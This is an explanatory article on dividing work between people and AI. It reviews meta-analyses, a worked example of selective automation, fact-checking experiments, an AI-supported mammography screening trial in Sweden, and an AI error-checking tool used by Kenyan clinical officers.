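| People with AI compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
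|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating something such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

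One of the pooled studies used the same interface for detecting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in pictures, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. People got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was less than the AI got alone. They got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

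The comparison is slightly harsh, because the researchers could pick the better of the two after seeing the scores, while an organisation has to choose in advance. It also provides little evidence about dividing the work, because in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

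Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents find and read the studies, 420 papers in all. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is only a correlation, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers also checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage.

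A much stronger AI can make it harder for a person to add anything. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) showed mathematically that a team's success depends on each side correcting the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they identified a "dominance trap", in which people correct an AI less when it is much more accurate than they are. Even with automation bias, a team can still do better than either the person or the AI alone if the two tend to make different mistakes.

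Experiments with the same AI models can have opposite results. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), people gave the AI's advice only about a quarter of the weight they should have, and GPT-4o alone did better than people working with it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They also did better with the AI than by themselves on questions it couldn't solve, so they must have gained something from it besides finished answers.

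### Three ways to split the work

Organisations already use three arrangements that don't require a person and an AI to decide every case together. Selective automation saves the most human time because people handle only the cases where the AI's confidence is below a set threshold. Double reading takes more human time and needs a rule for resolving disagreements, but one reader can catch what the other missed. With a checking AI, a person does the work first, and the AI warns them only if it finds a possible error. The person still makes the decision, so the benefit depends on whether they act on the warnings.

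### A thousand cases

Suppose an office has 1,000 cases. The AI is confident about 700 of them and gets 95% of those right. On the other 300, it gets 65% right, while people working alone get 75% right. When people see the AI's advice on every case, they get 90% of the confident cases right and 76% of the others.

| Who decides | Right on the 700 confident cases | Right on the other 300 | Total |
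|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 665 | 195 | 86.0% |
| People with advice on every case | 630 | 228 | 85.8% |
| AI decides the 700, people alone decide the 300 | 665 | 225 | 89.0% |
| AI decides the 700, people with advice decide the 300 | 665 | 228 | 89.3% |

Advising people on every case gains three right answers on the 300 cases but loses 35 on the 700, because people overrule confident advice that is right more often than they correct confident advice that is wrong. Dividing the cases avoids that loss, and advising people on the remaining cases then adds only 0.3 points.

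Fairly small changes would reverse the order:

| What changes | Dividing, no advice | Advice on every case | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.0% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| People alone get 60% of the 300 right | 84.5% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| Advised people get 95% of the 700 right | 89.0% | 89.3% | 86.0% |
| Advised people get 87% of the 300 right | 89.0% | 89.1% | 86.0% |
| The AI gets only 90% of the 700 right | 85.5% | 85.8% | 82.5% |

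The last row assumes that advised people would do as well with a worse AI as they did before, which favours them. Dividing the cases therefore works best when the AI's confidence is accurate, people are better than the AI on the cases it passes to them, and they tend to overrule it when they shouldn't.

### Designing the division in advance

An office could test many thresholds and ways of showing advice, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Agarwal and colleagues developed a shortcut. They first measure V(x), the share of cases people get right when they see that the AI gives a probability x that the answer is yes. If the AI's probabilities are calibrated, the AI alone would be right with probability x by answering yes and 1 − x by answering no. The best accuracy for each case is then:

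best accuracy = the largest of V(x), x and 1 − x

If V(x) is the largest, a person should see the figure and decide. Otherwise the AI should decide. Economists call V a *sufficient statistic*, because a designer who knows it doesn't need to know why people respond as they do.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer words it or which other cases the AI has already decided. The simple formula above applies when people see the AI's exact figure, but designers can also use the full method to find out when a vaguer figure would work better. For example, if seeing that the AI was confident made people much lazier, the designer could tell from the shape of V and group several probabilities together.

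Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements with help from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They could look things up, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a better chance of winning $20 if their estimates were accurate. Three points on the resulting curve show how the rule works:

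| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI decides | Person sees the figure and decides |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% right | 73% right |
| 57% | 57% right | 64% right |
| 81% | 81% right | 79% right |

People helped only where the AI was unsure, from about 33% to 69%. In the second stage, new participants tried policies derived from the curve and some simpler ones.

| Policy | Right answers |
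|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's figure on every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its figure | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its figure | 74.9% |

The predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 points of these results. Dividing the statements clearly helped, but showing people the AI's figure on the remaining ones added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The AI was unsure about those statements, so its figure gave people little information. Dividing also saved time. People spent about 45 seconds on each statement when they judged all of them with the AI's figure in view. With the confident cases automated and no figures shown, they spent about 16 seconds per statement, averaged over all statements, including the automated ones.

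Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to underweight the AI's figure would raise it by only 0.1 points. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its figure was 50%, but this did little harm to their own judgement.

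A statistical model that combined people's estimates with the AI's was right 75.3% of the time, hardly more often than the best division of cases. In this task, then, there was little left to gain from a more elaborate exchange between people and the AI.

The participants were amateurs, and professionals may err differently. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists judged their own abilities well but gave the AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a trial in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays no better on average with AI advice than without it, because they gave the advice too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads the lab behind that trial, also proposes dividing the cases, with clinicians getting AI advice only when they are unsure.

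As AI improves, the best division leaves fewer cases to people. Agarwal and colleagues used their curve to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. On its own, the model was right on 86.4% of statements. The best division would raise that to only 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%. Showing people the model's figure on every statement would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's figures as they did to GPT-4o's. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors, they also found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

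### When advice on the hard cases helps

A Google DeepMind experiment found a larger benefit from helping people with the cases the AI passes to them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid judgements that gave the most common answer.

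The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on 60.5% and the people on 71.3%. Letting the people decide those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested ten kinds of help. When people saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. Showing only the search results and quotations it had found worked best. This raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that people were now right on about 85% of the sentences they judged. In Agarwal's experiment, by contrast, people saw only a probability, often close to 50%, and had nothing new to check.

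About five or six people judged each sentence, so an office with one reviewer per case should expect weaker results. The evidence also stopped helping as people got better with practice, and by then the more leading kinds of help made their answers worse. An office that divides its cases would have to retest its choice of help as its staff improve.

### Two readers for breast scans

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that after two radiologists have read the same breast scan, a consensus conference may settle the doubtful cases. The rule for settling disagreements matters a good deal. Suppose each reader catches 75% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, and their errors are independent. Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would catch 94% of cancers but recall almost 10% of healthy women.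 Recalling only those flagged by both would catch 56% of cancers and recall 0.25% of healthy women. A conference is meant to catch most of the extra cancers without most of the false alarms.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of screening. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer, so a programme that never recalled anyone would be right more than 99% of the time. Researchers instead report *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening finds, and *specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

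The largest trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or more. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) gives the number of cancers and readings.

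| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (diagnosed between screenings) | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, without significantly more false alarms. But the gain in sensitivity overstates how many dangerous misses the AI prevented. The two groups were almost the same size, so they should have contained about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings, and that reduction could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found only later. Finding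 them early will help some women but may lead others to treatment they never needed.

At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial also wasn't selective automation. The AI determined how many radiologists read each scan and also advised them, so the trial can't show which helped more. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two studies that help separate these effects. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8%. In another Swedish study, replacing one of two radiologists with an AI that read independently raised detection by 4%. The AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, a difference within the study's accepted margin. The review advises against averaging the three studies because they were designed to answer different questions.

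### An AI that checks the doctor's work

Clinical officers provide much of the primary care in Kenya after three years of training, often with no senior colleague to ask. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. It used GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit and displayed a red alert if it found a potentially serious error. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it.

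Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. To find out how often the tool improved care, experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. The experts judged the notes, so some of this gain may reflect better record-keeping.

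Patients' health improved less clearly, if at all. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment may have reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. The tool had no detectable effect on whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly.

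Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many of these patients would have recovered whatever the officer did. He adds that even a real improvement in reasoning may change outcomes too little to measure. That is plausible when treatment fails for only one patient in fifty, but it isn't evidence that patients benefited. A clinic could reasonably spend four cents per patient on the tool to reduce errors, as long as it doesn't promise better health.

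The officers also left much of the tool's advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92%. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' choice was justified in only 28% of cases. Because most of the advice was good, the main problem was probably underreliance. Checking the officers after they have formed a view may protect them from bad advice, but it can't help if they ignore good warnings.

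### Mistakes that no one sees

In the invented office, dividing the cases leaves 110 errors, fewer than any other arrangement except dividing them with advice on the hard cases. But 35 of those errors are among the 700 cases that nobody reads. If the AI's confidence became less reliable, perhaps because a new kind of case arrived, errors in the unread cases would increase without anyone noticing.

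Random checks would reduce this risk. If someone rechecks one confident case in ten without seeing the AI's answer, they should find three or four errors in the 70 cases they check. That is too few to show whether the error rate has changed. After ten batches, they should have found about 35 errors, or 70 if the rate had doubled, and that difference would be hard to miss. But a checker who is wrong on one case in ten would raise more false alarms than they would find real errors, so a second reader or the eventual outcome should settle each disagreement.

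The threshold should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A clinic might let an AI clear only the scans it rates as almost certainly healthy, and send every suspected cancer to a radiologist, even if this means automating fewer cases.

People may judge the remaining cases differently when they know why they received them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians missed more diagnoses when an AI withheld uncertain predictions, perhaps because they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. In the invented office, dividing the cases would remain better than using the AI alone until people's accuracy on the hard cases fell from 75% to 65%.

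People may also lose practice. After the division, they would judge 300 cases instead of 1,000, and all 300 would be difficult. A trainee would see few ordinary cases to learn from, and an experienced reviewer might forget what they look like. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure this, though the chess trial and the Polish colonoscopy study give some reason for concern. The random checks would also help with this by giving people a steady supply of ordinary cases to judge by themselves.

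Responsibility is harder to divide. If the AI wrongly rejects one of the 700 claims, no caseworker made that decision, but a manager chose the threshold that let the AI decide it alone. The office could name the manager, record the evidence for the threshold and let claimants appeal to someone with time to read the file. Where the law or public opinion rules out automatic decisions, the better comparison is between people with and without AI advice. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's figure on every statement raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, and a simpler three-level signal worked equally well.
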